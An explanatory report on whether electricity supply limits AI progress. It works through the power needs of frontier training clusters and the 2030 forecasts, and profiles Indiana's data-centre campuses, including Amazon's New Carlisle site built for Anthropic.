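# Electricity as a limit on AI progress, with Indiana's data-centre build-out as a case

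## Data-centre clusters, electricity and the grid: the basics

Companies train and run the most capable AI models in data centres, buildings full of specialised computer chips. The largest are grouped on sites that draw as much electricity as a big city. By mid-2026, AI computing worldwide was using about as much power as New York State does at peak demand, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI. If the electricity system cannot keep up, AI progress may slow down, or the companies may find ways to work around the shortage.

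Indiana is a good place to examine both questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five American sites would pass one gigawatt in 2026. The first on its list was the campus that Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, in northern Indiana. Before the data centres came, the state's electricity demand had barely changed for nearly two decades.

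### Power, energy and the peak

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One GW is 1,000 MW. Energy is the amount used over a period of time, and for whole states and countries it is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A campus that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. American power plants generated a record 4,430 TWh in 2025, according to *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026), written for the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). One such campus would use about 0.2% of that total.

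Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Seattle uses about 9 TWh of electricity a year, almost the same as that campus. That is an average of roughly 1 GW, but a city's demand varies with the hour and the weather, and Ostrovsky puts Seattle's peak at about 1.7 GW. Peak demand is the highest power a region draws at one time, and its power plants and lines have to be able to meet it even if it lasts only an hour.

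The load factor is average power divided by maximum power. Seattle's is about 60% on the figures above. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a consultants' study that the data-centre company CloudHQ paid for, gives the usual range as 80–90% for data centres and 30–40% for homes. American power systems as a whole average 53%, according to *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a presentation from Duke University's Nicholas Institute. Some utilities have assumed 96% for new loads in their forecasts. Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using 'unrealistically high load factors'* reports that a vice-president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies called this unrealistic, since even AI sites stop for maintenance. At a more ordinary 85%, the 1 GW campus uses 7.4 TWh a year, compared with 8.76 TWh at 100%.

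Load factor also explains why press estimates of the number of homes that "equal" a data centre vary about fourfold. An average American household uses around 29 kilowatt-hours a day, an average draw of 1.2 kilowatts (kW), so 1 GW matches about 830,000 homes; Epoch AI rounds this to a million. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) equates a 1.2 GW campus in Texas with only 313,000 homes, because it counts them at peak load, when each draws about 3.8 kW. The larger count compares energy use over the year, while the smaller is closer to a grid planner's concern with how much equipment must be available when demand is highest.

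### What a cluster does with its electricity

A cluster is a set of AI chips that an operator links so that they can work on one job. A campus is the group of buildings on one site that houses the cluster. Much of the computing goes into training, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. The unit of training computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic. A recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ of them. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final training runs of the models they do release.

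Data centres then use electricity for inference, the work of answering users. A 100-word message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, so a household would have to send more than 400 a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. Inference is a large load because of the volume of messages. ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, also use far more energy than a chat.

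Chips that share a job must exchange data constantly, and they do it fastest over short distances, so operators pack them tightly. According to Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Nearly all of that power becomes heat. Fans cannot remove it quickly enough, so pumps push liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building get rid of the heat.

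The chillers need electricity too, so a campus has two power figures. IT power runs the computing equipment, while facility power also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. A campus with 1 GW of facility power therefore has about 770 MW for computing, while one with 1 GW of IT power needs a supply of about 1.3 GW. The AI chips use less than half of the facility's power, because IT power also runs ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment.

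Operators want this equipment running day and night because it is so expensive. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion of capital for each gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. If that hardware has a useful life of five years (an assumption for illustration), leaving a gigawatt's worth idle for an hour wastes nearly $700,000. Most sites keep diesel generators for power failures. The cost of idle hardware also makes operators wary of curtailment, in which a utility or grid operator cuts a customer's power use for some hours when the grid is short of power.

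### Who supplies the electricity

An American data centre usually buys its electricity from a utility, the company that runs the local wires and often owns power plants as well. Two sets of wires down every street would be wasteful, so governments generally give each utility its own territory. In exchange, the utility must serve everyone there, and the state controls its prices. *Indiana's Energy Landscape* (Wilson, 2025) describes this system in Indiana, where the regulator is the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (IURC). For the five investor-owned utilities and a few municipal ones, the IURC sets rates that cover the cost of service and allow a reasonable return on investment. It also approves new power plants, and every three years the larger suppliers file plans with it for meeting demand over the next 20 years.

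Many states have moved away from this model since the 1990s and opened generation to competition. Resources for the Future's *US Electricity Markets 101* reports that utilities that own both plants and wires now serve only about a third of American demand. Indiana has kept most of the older arrangement. Independent companies build wind and solar farms there, but, as Wilson explained in September 2025, they may sell only into the wholesale market, not directly to retail customers. A developer who picks a site in Indiana is in effect also picking a utility, unless it uses on-site generation (power plants at the data centre).

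The grid operator balances supply and demand across many utilities, plans transmission and runs the wholesale market. According to the US Department of Energy's *How it Works*, it owns no power plants or lines and does not set household prices. Supply must match demand at every moment. If supply falls short, the frequency of the current drops, some generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the shortage gets worse. To prevent a collapse, the operator orders utilities to cut off customers in rotation, as happened in Texas over three days in February 2021. To keep such outages rare, planners plan for enough capacity to meet expected peak demand plus a reserve margin.

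Indiana has two grid operators. Duke Energy, AES Indiana, NIPSCO, CenterPoint Energy and the cooperative Hoosier Energy belong to MISO, whose region runs from Minnesota to Louisiana. Indiana Michigan Power belongs to PJM, the country's largest grid, which reaches from Chicago to New Jersey. Two smaller suppliers, the Indiana Municipal Power Agency and the Wabash Valley Power Alliance, take part in both. So two data-centre campuses in neighbouring counties can come under different wholesale markets and planning rules. Either would count as a large load, meaning a single customer big enough to need its own grid study, usually one that draws tens of megawatts or more.

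### Two decades without growth

American electricity use was essentially flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. The EIA's *After more than a decade of little change* (2025) explains that more efficient appliances and a shift from factories towards services, which use less energy, offset growth in the population and the economy. Koomey's *Our latest summary and graphs about US energy, electricity, and GDP* finds no growth in electricity use between 2018 and 2023.

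Utilities also entered this period with spare capacity from the large expansions of the 1980s and 1990s. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Rob Gramlich, the president of Grid Strategies, said the industry had "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". Wilson notes that new plants in Indiana mainly replaced old ones that were closing. The State of Indiana's *2026 Indiana Energy Plan* (2026), a draft from the governor's energy task force, concedes that the state's ways of planning, permitting and financing suited steady, incremental growth and have not kept pace.

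In three years, utilities' forecasts of five-year growth in national peak demand rose from 24 GW to 166 GW, according to Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025). Data centres account for about 55% of the newer figure. The same forecasts have energy use growing by 5.7% a year and the peak by only 3.7%, probably because data centres have high load factors. Some of this growth will never appear. Utilities expected 90 GW of new data-centre load by 2030, while independent analysts expected about 65 GW. One likely reason for the gap, according to Energy Central, is that developers reserve power at several sites but intend to build at only one. Even 65 GW is a large increase for an industry that had barely grown for most of twenty years.

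Data-centre developers typically ask for power within about two years, Osmonbekov reports, while American power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating commercially. Developers now use the term "speed to power" for the time from choosing a site to having usable electricity there.

### What "bottleneck" can mean

People in the industry often call electricity the bottleneck for AI. Economists call such a bottleneck a binding constraint, meaning that more of that input would raise output but more of the others would not.

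Take a company with two inputs, racks of chips and megawatts. Each rack needs 130 kW of facility power (100 for the equipment, 30 for cooling and losses), and the site has 130 MW, enough for 1,000 racks. If the company owns 1,500 racks, 500 of them sit in a warehouse. Buying more racks would achieve nothing, while another 13 MW would let it switch on 100 more. Power binds. If the company owns only 600 racks, 52 MW goes unused, and chips bind. As a formula:

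racks running = the smaller of (racks owned) and (megawatts ÷ 0.13)

A company that is short of power can partly make up for it with more efficient chips, which do more computing per megawatt. Whether electricity is the limit can also vary by site and from year to year. Computing is only one input to AI progress, alongside data and research ideas, so a limit on electricity could slow the building of clusters more than it slows AI progress.

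It matters, too, what exactly is short, because "the energy problem" is a name for at least three different things.

One is a shortage of energy over the year, when power plants and fuel cannot produce enough terawatt-hours. The United States shows little sign of this so far. Data centres use 4–5% of the country's electricity and may use 9–17% by 2030, according to EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), a set of scenarios from the power industry's research institute. Reaching the top of that range would require a lot of new generation. But a system with a load factor of 53% has plants that sit idle for much of the year, and some of them could run more.

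Another is too little capacity at the peak, a shortage that may last only a few hours. A grid can be full on a few hot afternoons or cold mornings and have plenty of spare capacity in March. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) estimates that existing American power systems could take on 76 GW of constant new load if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their maximum yearly use, equivalent to about 22 hours at full power. The estimate leaves out transmission limits, so the true room is probably smaller, at least in some places.

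The third is a slow connection to the grid. Interconnection is the process of studying, approving and building the link between the grid and a new customer or power plant, and it can delay a campus even where energy and capacity are available nearby. Works in Progress and Mytton's *AI's power problem* both identify this as the American problem, and Mytton calls power delivery the binding constraint. The median new power plant waited less than 20 months for interconnection in 2005 and 55 months by 2023.

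These problems affect one another. When new power plants wait years to connect, the region has less capacity at its next peak, and a utility that expects to be short at the peak will delay connecting new customers. Gramlich points out that utilities do not generally connect a customer they cannot serve reliably. In a shortage, an AI company is therefore more likely to get a later contract date, or a connection that the utility may interrupt, than to experience a blackout.

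## How much power a frontier AI cluster needs

An AI company's wait for a grid connection depends partly on how much power it requests. The power needed by a cluster that trains frontier models is determined by the size of the computation, the time allowed for it and the efficiency of the chips.

### From computation to megawatts

The formula is:

facility power = training FLOP ÷ (duration × FLOP per joule × utilisation) × overhead

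Duration is in seconds. FLOP per joule is the chip's efficiency, the number of operations it performs at top speed for each joule (one watt for one second). Utilisation is the fraction of that top speed that a training run achieves. It is below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Overhead covers the rest of the servers, the networking equipment and the cooling.

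Suppose a training run needs 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and has to finish in 120 days. That is ten times the computation used to train Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Grok 4's training run is the largest known, according to Epoch AI. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so a run of this size would be on trend for the end of 2026.

Suppose the developer uses Nvidia's B200 chip. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared, rates the chip at 1,000 watts and 2.27 times the speed of the older H100. Epoch AI puts the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that lets chips calculate faster. The B200 therefore reaches about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 4.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Training runs typically achieve 30–40% utilisation, so 35% is a fair middle value.

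1. There are 10.4 million seconds in 120 days, so the cluster has to perform 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations a second.
2. At 35% utilisation, each B200 contributes about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ of them. The run needs roughly 306,000 chips.
3. At 1,000 watts each, the chips draw 306 MW.
4. The other parts of the servers multiply this by 1.53, which makes 468 MW. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply it by 1.14, for 534 MW of IT power. Cooling and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4, for 747 MW of facility power.

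The three multipliers in the last step come from Epoch AI, which took the first two from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems (the same generation of chip) and averaged two industry estimates for the third. Their product is 2.44, so the chips account for about 40% of the facility's power at full load. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives 50–60% for the chips' share of energy in the largest cloud companies' data centres. Cooling explains much of the difference. Google reports an average ratio of facility energy to IT energy of 1.1, and using that instead of 1.4 raises the chips' share to 52%.

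Running at full power for 120 days, the cluster would use 2.15 TWh. That is about 0.05% of what American power plants generate in a year, so the energy itself is easy to find, but getting 747 MW at a single site is much harder.

Every input in the formula multiplies or divides the answer, so it is simple to see how far each one moves it:

| Input changed | Example | Changed to | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
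| None | | | 750 MW |
| Training computation | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7,500 MW |
| Duration | 120 days | 90 days | 1,000 MW |
| Duration | 120 days | 180 days | 500 MW |
| Utilisation | 35% | 30% | 870 MW |
| Utilisation | 35% | 40% | 650 MW |
| Chip | B200 | H100 | 1,190 MW |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit | 1,490 MW |
| Cooling and losses | 1.4 | 1.2 | 640 MW |

These changes compound, so a developer training in 16-bit on H100s would need about 2.4 GW for this run, while one with B200s, 40% utilisation and 180 days for training would need less than 450 MW. The number format has the largest effect on the power requirement after the amount of computation. Developers trained most models up to mid-2025 in 16-bit, although DeepSeek and Nvidia had already trained some at least partly in 8-bit. The 8-bit figure is also a little optimistic, since utilisation may fall when the arithmetic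 speeds up and the rest of the system does not.

Grok 3 provides a rough check on the formula. EPRI estimates that xAI trained the model with about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, possibly over 120 days, on at least 100,000 H100s at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. For that computation and duration, the formula gives 111,000 chips, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 35% utilisation. At 1.5 kW per chip, EPRI's figure for an H100 with its overheads, they would draw 167 MW, about 11% more than the site's capacity. This check is weaker than it looks because outsiders often estimate a model's training computation from the same chip counts and dates.

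For most models, training computation is the least certain input to a power estimate, because developers seldom publish it. Epoch AI inferred a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars". A power estimate based on that range is uncertain by a factor of about nine, and assumptions about the chip add further uncertainty.

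### Why power roughly doubles each year

The same formula works for growth rates. If training computation quadruples in a year, and runs last 26% longer on chips that are 40% more efficient, then

growth in power = 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27

This calculation, from EPRI, agrees well with historical data. Power for the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year since 2018. The power capacity of the leading AI supercomputers, which EPRI's paper takes from a separate dataset, has grown by a factor of 1.95 a year.

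Growth in training computation may have sped up since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts it at five times a year. Dividing that by the same two factors gives power growth of 2.8 times a year, which is faster than any measured power trend. The datasets cover different models and years, so the calculation supports only a rough estimate that power somewhat more than doubles each year.

The 40% annual improvement in efficiency is based on nine widely used AI chips. A broader set of 47 graphics chips improved by only 26% a year, and the step from H100 to B200 works out at about 27% a year. For its forecast, EPRI averages the 40% and 26% trends to get 33%, then adds a scenario in which the industry moves to 8-bit training within five years, which raises the rate to 52%. One study that EPRI cites estimates that processors of the current kind could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient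 before they reach physical limits. Cooling offers much smaller savings, because facility power can never fall below IT power. Google's ratio of facility power to IT power is already 1.1, so it could save another 9% at most.

Longer training runs are a less dependable way to limit power demand. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train, and the longest disclosed run among recent large models took 180. A run longer than 14 or 15 months isn't worthwhile, because chips and algorithms improve so fast that a competitor could start later, finish on the same day and have a better model. Companies that release new models every few months have reason to keep runs much shorter than that. EPRI therefore expects durations to grow by 10–20% a year, down from 26–50%. If computation still grows 4.2 times a year, power must grow about 2.6 times a year to make up the difference. Companies could also accept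 slower growth in computation, and then the older rate of 2.2 times a year is the better guide to power growth.

Two decades of more efficient appliances helped hold American electricity use flat, but more efficient chips have not done the same for AI. Households don't usually buy more refrigerators because the new ones are more efficient, but AI developers tend to respond to more efficient chips by using more computation. Models keep improving as the computation behind them grows, and cheaper operations make larger models affordable. Ostrovsky adds that better models attract more customers, who need still more computation.

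Better algorithms have brought even larger savings than better chips. EPRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality falls by about two-thirds each year. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention for matching an American model with about a tenth of the computation. These savings did not appear to reduce total demand, since every large American cloud company still announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year.

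AI's power demand follows spending because chips are improving at similar rates in computation per watt (about 40% a year) and computation per dollar (about 30% a year). A dollar of AI hardware therefore draws roughly as much power as before. EPRI estimates that the $371 billion Bloomberg expected the large cloud companies to invest in 2025 would pay for about 10 GW. If a company had plenty of money but could not get more power, better chips would let it do more computing on the same connection, and its power demand would stay the same.

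### What the satellite images show

Companies announce large campuses but seldom publish how much power one can use today. Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers examine satellite images, permits and company disclosures for each site. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, so the researchers can estimate its IT power from the size of the cooling equipment outside. When the type and number of chips are public, they use a more reliable method and multiply the chip count by the server power per chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the survey covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity.

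Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the leading site, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, at 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 MW. The estimates cover only IT power, so they are lower than the "gigawatt campus" figures in company announcements and utility filings. To get facility power, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else.

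According to Epoch AI, the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity in January 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 13 MW. By August 2024 the record for a single data centre was 237 MW, and by June 2026 it was 946 MW, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the records since mid-2024 and reported in September 2026 that the record had doubled every ten months, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. It had only six records to fit, and two of those were New Carlisle breaking its own record. When Epoch AI varied the dates and sizes within their likely errors, the yearly growth factor ranged from 1.5 to 2.9.

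The next two record-holders, due by early 2027, fall roughly on the curve. Three more, due in 2028, would each have about half the power the curve predicts. The last of them, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would reach 2,263 MW. In a separate fit that allows for a change of pace, the record power doubles only every 20 months from now on. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, which seems right because it depends on five future record-holders whose opening dates may all change.

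Computing capacity has grown faster than power. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had grown 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. It rose from 80,000 to 760,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the site's top speed. If computing grows 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, computing per watt must be growing by about 43% a year, close to the 40% calculated from chip specifications. The two figures are close partly because the researchers have no chip count for most sites, so they estimate computing capacity from the power estimate and the efficiency of the chips that the company probably uses.

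Better chips may also partly make up for any slowdown in power growth. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana should have about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power when it sets its record in 2028, compared with roughly 1,200 at Colossus 2 in mid-2026. In its June analysis, Epoch AI expected the computing record to stall until the second half of 2027 and then return to its trend.

Epoch AI estimates that running all the world's AI chips at full load at the same moment would have taken about 30 GW at the end of 2025. It estimated how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold, multiplied the number of each type by its rated power, and multiplied the sum by 2.5 to account for everything else in a data centre. Actual use is lower because some chips will have been in transit or in storage, and because AI servers average about 70% of their rated power, according to one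 estimate in EPRI's paper.

### Forecasts for 2030

In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run in 2030 would need more than 4 GW, and that AI data centres in the United States could need more than 50 GW. Less than a year later, Ostrovsky put these figures at about 10 GW and 100 GW if trends continue. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that AI worldwide may need up to 327 GW by 2030.

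| Forecast for 2030 | Largest training run | AI capacity, United States | AI capacity, world |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, August 2025 | 4–16 GW | over 50 GW | over 100 GW |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | about 10 GW | about 100 GW | not given |
| RAND, reported by ITU | not given | not given | up to 327 GW |

There is hardly any disagreement about the single run. EPRI starts from a trend line that stood at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth at the historical rate of 2.2 times a year brings that to 4.1 GW, the "more than 4 GW" in the headline. EPRI's central rate of 2.6 times a year gives 9.5 GW, close to Ostrovsky's figure. Reaching 16 GW, the top of the range, would require growth of 2.9 times a year, which EPRI thinks is less likely to be achievable.

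The two American totals differ mainly because they have different starting points. EPRI assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and projected growth from those 5 GW at several rates. Extending the recent growth in installed chips, 64% a year, gave 60 GW in 2030. An aggressive expansion of chip production gave 70 GW, steady 40% growth in the cloud companies' investment gave 50 GW, and a cautious investment forecast from Bloomberg gave 30 GW.

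The later count, based on chip sales, put the world's AI capacity at 30 GW at the end of 2025. The two baselines come from different methods and different points in the year, but the gap between them is too large for that to affect the conclusion much. If half of the 30 GW was American, the US had 15 GW at the start of 2026. Growth of 27% a year would bring that to 50 GW by the end of 2030, and 46% a year would bring it to 100 GW. The 50 GW figure, which looked bold in 2025, therefore now implies a sharp slowdown, and even 100 GW requires slower growth than the 64% a year EPRI took from the chip trend. At 64%, the US would reach almost 180 GW. RAND's figure of 327 GW for the world requires growth of 61% a year from the 30 GW baseline.

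This suggests that 50 GW is now near the bottom of the plausible range, unless investment falls or the power cannot be delivered, and none of these extrapolations models either possibility in any detail. But 100 GW is not a safe prediction, because fast growth is harder to sustain from a larger base and the half share is a guess. In the supercomputer dataset that EPRI cites, the United States had 75% of computing performance. For comparison, all of American industry drew an average of 120 GW in 2025.

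### Experiments and inference

One training run needs the 747 MW in the worked example for as long as it lasts. A company needs a good deal more power in total, because it has other computing to run. Ostrovsky reports that the final training run took less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of the three companies with estimates: OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

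Developers run the experiments that take up much of the rest partly to avoid expensive mistakes. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said companies were "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find out which training methods work best. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer wants to be sure of the algorithm before betting on a very large run. The article presents Grok 4 as a cautionary example, since xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model but it was not markedly better than its smaller rivals.

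The share that goes to inference is less certain. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for 2024 was $3 billion for training, $2 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. Older figures from Google and Facebook show a larger share for inference, which took 70% of AI power capacity at Facebook. In 2025, Epoch AI described the split between training, experiments and inference as roughly equal. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, shift the balance towards inference. But the more a company spends on answering users, the more it gains from training a model that answers them cheaply, which shifts the balance back towards training.

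Suppose a company carries out the 747 MW run once a year, the run uses 20% of its research and development computing, and inference uses a third of all its computing. Averaged over twelve months, the run draws 246 MW. All research and development then averages 1.2 GW, and the whole company about 1.8 GW, around two and a half times the 747 MW that its largest run draws while under way. The demand is continuous because the company moves the chips to other work when a training run ends.

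Much of this other computing can be spread across several sites. Inference does not need a large networked cluster, so a company can divide it among many ordinary sites. If inference and experiments keep growing faster than the final training run, total demand could grow as forecast while the largest campus grows more slowly, which would be easier for any one utility to handle. Companies are still building very large campuses, though, and a site that opens for training can switch to inference as its chips age.

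The largest training run also cannot outgrow the rest of the industry indefinitely. Grok 3's 150 MW was about 3% of EPRI's estimate of American AI capacity in 2025. A 10 GW run in 2030 would take 10% if capacity reached 100 GW, and several companies are likely to be training models of that size at once. Training computation is growing fivefold each year, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Developers have outpaced this supply by taking a larger share of AI computing, and they still have room to do so because Epoch AI estimates that most of it lies outside the top frontier companies. Once they have taken that share, their growth will depend on total chip production, which would be hard to speed up when investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Even at the slower rate, with chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, the power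 needed for newly sold chips would still grow by almost 80% a year.

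## What is being built in Indiana

Most of the AI computing now running in Indiana is at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which has an estimated 1,037 MW of IT power. Meta's Jeffersonville campus has 178 MW. Google's first AI building at Fort Wayne was due to start up around the beginning of December 2026. The other large campuses are under construction or planned.

| Site | Owner (user) | Utility | Planned power | Running in late 2026 | Status |
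|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon (Anthropic) | Indiana Michigan Power | 2.2 GW | 1,037 MW IT | 18 of 32 buildings running |
| Fort Wayne | Google | Indiana Michigan Power | about 1 GW | 173 MW IT due in December | Under construction |
| Monrovia | Google | AES Indiana | not given | none | Under construction |
| Michigan City | Google | NIPSCO | not given | none | Under construction |
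| Jeffersonville | Meta | Duke Energy | 178 MW IT | 178 MW IT | Running |
| Lebanon | Meta | Wabash Valley Power Alliance | nearly 1 GW | none | Under construction |
| Hobart | Amazon | NIPSCO | not given | none | Planned |
| Wheatfield | Amazon | not given | not given | none | Construction began in November 2026 |
| LaPorte | Microsoft | Indiana Michigan Power | not given | none | Planned |

### New Carlisle

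The land at New Carlisle was corn and soybean fields in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* reports that clearing began that February and that seven buildings were running by June 2025, sixteen months later. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) says construction started in September 2024 and the seven buildings were running within seven months.

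| Date | Buildings running | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW |
| March 2028 (forecast) | 32 | 1,925 MW |

Each building has about 60 MW of IT power, enough to count as a large load by itself. *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* (neonvagabond.xyz) gives 525 MW for the first seven buildings, while Epoch AI gives 398 MW. The two figures are consistent if the larger one is facility power. The same is true of the figures for the completed campus, which are 2.2 GW in press reports and 1,925 MW of IT power from Epoch AI. Amazon has reserved all of the power for Anthropic.

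Amazon cools these servers directly with air, so Epoch AI has no external cooling equipment to measure. It instead tracks the roofs and backup generators, and assumes that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is complete. The best check on this came in October 2025, when the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, said that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. That matches seven buildings, at about 800 watts of IT power per chip. The step from 910 to 1,037 MW is less certain, because the latest satellite image, from June 2026, shows workers still installing generators and cooling around buildings 17 and 18, and Epoch AI estimated when they would finish.

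New Carlisle's 1,037 MW of IT power means about 1,240 MW of facility power at Epoch AI's usual overhead for Amazon. Epoch AI reports that large AI sites draw 60–80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. New Carlisle therefore probably averages between 750 and 1,000 MW, about as much as the city of San Diego. By the end of November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had passed it as the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, with 1,246 MW of IT power.

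The forecast for March 2028 assumes that the last fourteen buildings will take 22 months, as the first sixteen did from a similar stage. Epoch AI counts those months from May 2026, when it says foundations were visible, but it describes the land as bare in its note on the June image. If the note is right, the date may slip. The size of the expansion is better documented, because Epoch AI took it from an air-quality permit application. Amazon's latest request would give the campus 909 diesel generators with a combined 2,400 MW, according to *AI Data Center Build-Out Creates Unprecedented Risk to Hoosiers*, a web page by Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer and environmental advocacy group. That would be enough to back up the whole 2.2 GW.

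Epoch AI estimates that the campus has cost $39 billion so far and will cost $73 billion when complete. Press reports call it an $11 billion project, probably because that figure leaves out most of the chips.

### The other campuses

Google's Fort Wayne campus has taken longer than New Carlisle, although *Google Fort Wayne*, by Epoch AI, dates its first clearing to April 2024, only two months after New Carlisle's. One building had a roof by that September, but it does not seem to be for AI. Google laid the foundations of the first AI building in mid-2025, and Epoch AI expected it to open about eighteen months later with 173 MW of IT power. Four more should follow at intervals of about five months, bringing the site to 863 MW of IT power, or about 1 GW in total, by June 2028.

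The megawatts at an Indiana site are only a loose guide to how much AI work it can do. Fort Wayne would have less than half the power of the completed New Carlisle campus but about 70% more computing capacity (2.9 million H100-equivalents against 1.7 million). Per megawatt of IT power, it would have more than four times as much computing capacity as New Carlisle has today. This forecast depends on which chips Google installs. In June, Epoch AI expected 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Fort Wayne by April 2028, but the September forecast is over 2 million by then.

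*Data centers in Indiana*, by the project tracker Cleanview, lists two more Google campuses under construction, one at Monrovia in Morgan County and one at Michigan City in LaPorte County. Microsoft's planned campus at LaPorte is also in LaPorte County. The two LaPorte County campuses fall under different grid operators, because Microsoft is a customer of Indiana Michigan Power, which is in PJM, and Google's local supplier is NIPSCO, which is in MISO.

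Meta has finished a campus in Jeffersonville and is building a much larger one in Lebanon. Epoch AI's *Meta Jeffersonville* estimates that two buildings with Nvidia B300 chips began running in June 2026, 28 months after land clearing, and projects no further growth there. The Lebanon campus is a $10 billion project with a potential capacity approaching 1 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *AI's New Land Grab* (2026).

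Amazon is expanding beyond New Carlisle. NIPSCO is building 2,600 MW of gas plants at Wheatfield to serve several Amazon data centres, including one at Hobart, according to *Data Centers in Indiana and Surrounding States* (Inskeep, 2026), a presentation by Citizens Action Coalition's programme director. Amazon is also building a data centre at Wheatfield itself, on a 304-acre site where *Amazon breaks ground on $7B Wheatfield data center campus* (Inside INdiana Business, 2026) reported the start of work in November.

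Cleanview's list of campuses under construction leaves out Hobart, LaPorte and Lebanon. Citizens Action Coalition reports that building is under way in Lebanon, so the list may be out of date.

### Why companies chose Indiana

Inskeep's reasons for the build-out include power lines, gas pipelines, fibre-optic cables, roads, cheap land and labour, low taxes, nearby population centres and a low risk of hurricanes and wildfires. He also blames subsidies and the industry's influence over legislators and regulators. Data Center Frontier, a trade publication with a friendlier view of the industry, also cites abundant land, utilities that plan ahead and incentives for power. Axios' *As another data center stalls, Indiana lawmakers try to sweeten the pot* (2026) adds plentiful water.

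Existing power lines and pipelines save time. A campus near high-voltage lines needs less new transmission, and a utility can build gas plants sooner where a pipeline already runs. NIPSCO is putting the new gas plants at Wheatfield, on the site of an existing large coal-fired power station. A gigawatt campus also needs a lot of land. Inskeep gives 1,500 acres for Lebanon and 2,000 for New Carlisle, although DataCenterNews reports 1,200 for New Carlisle.

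Indiana also gives large data centres tax breaks. A 2019 law lets the state exempt them from sales tax on equipment and electricity for up to 50 years, and counties and towns can reduce their property taxes. Companies can renew the sales-tax exemption by investing more, according to *Data centers*, a fact sheet from Indiana University's Environmental Resilience Institute. Citizens Action Coalition puts the exemption's cost to the state at $655 million in 2025.

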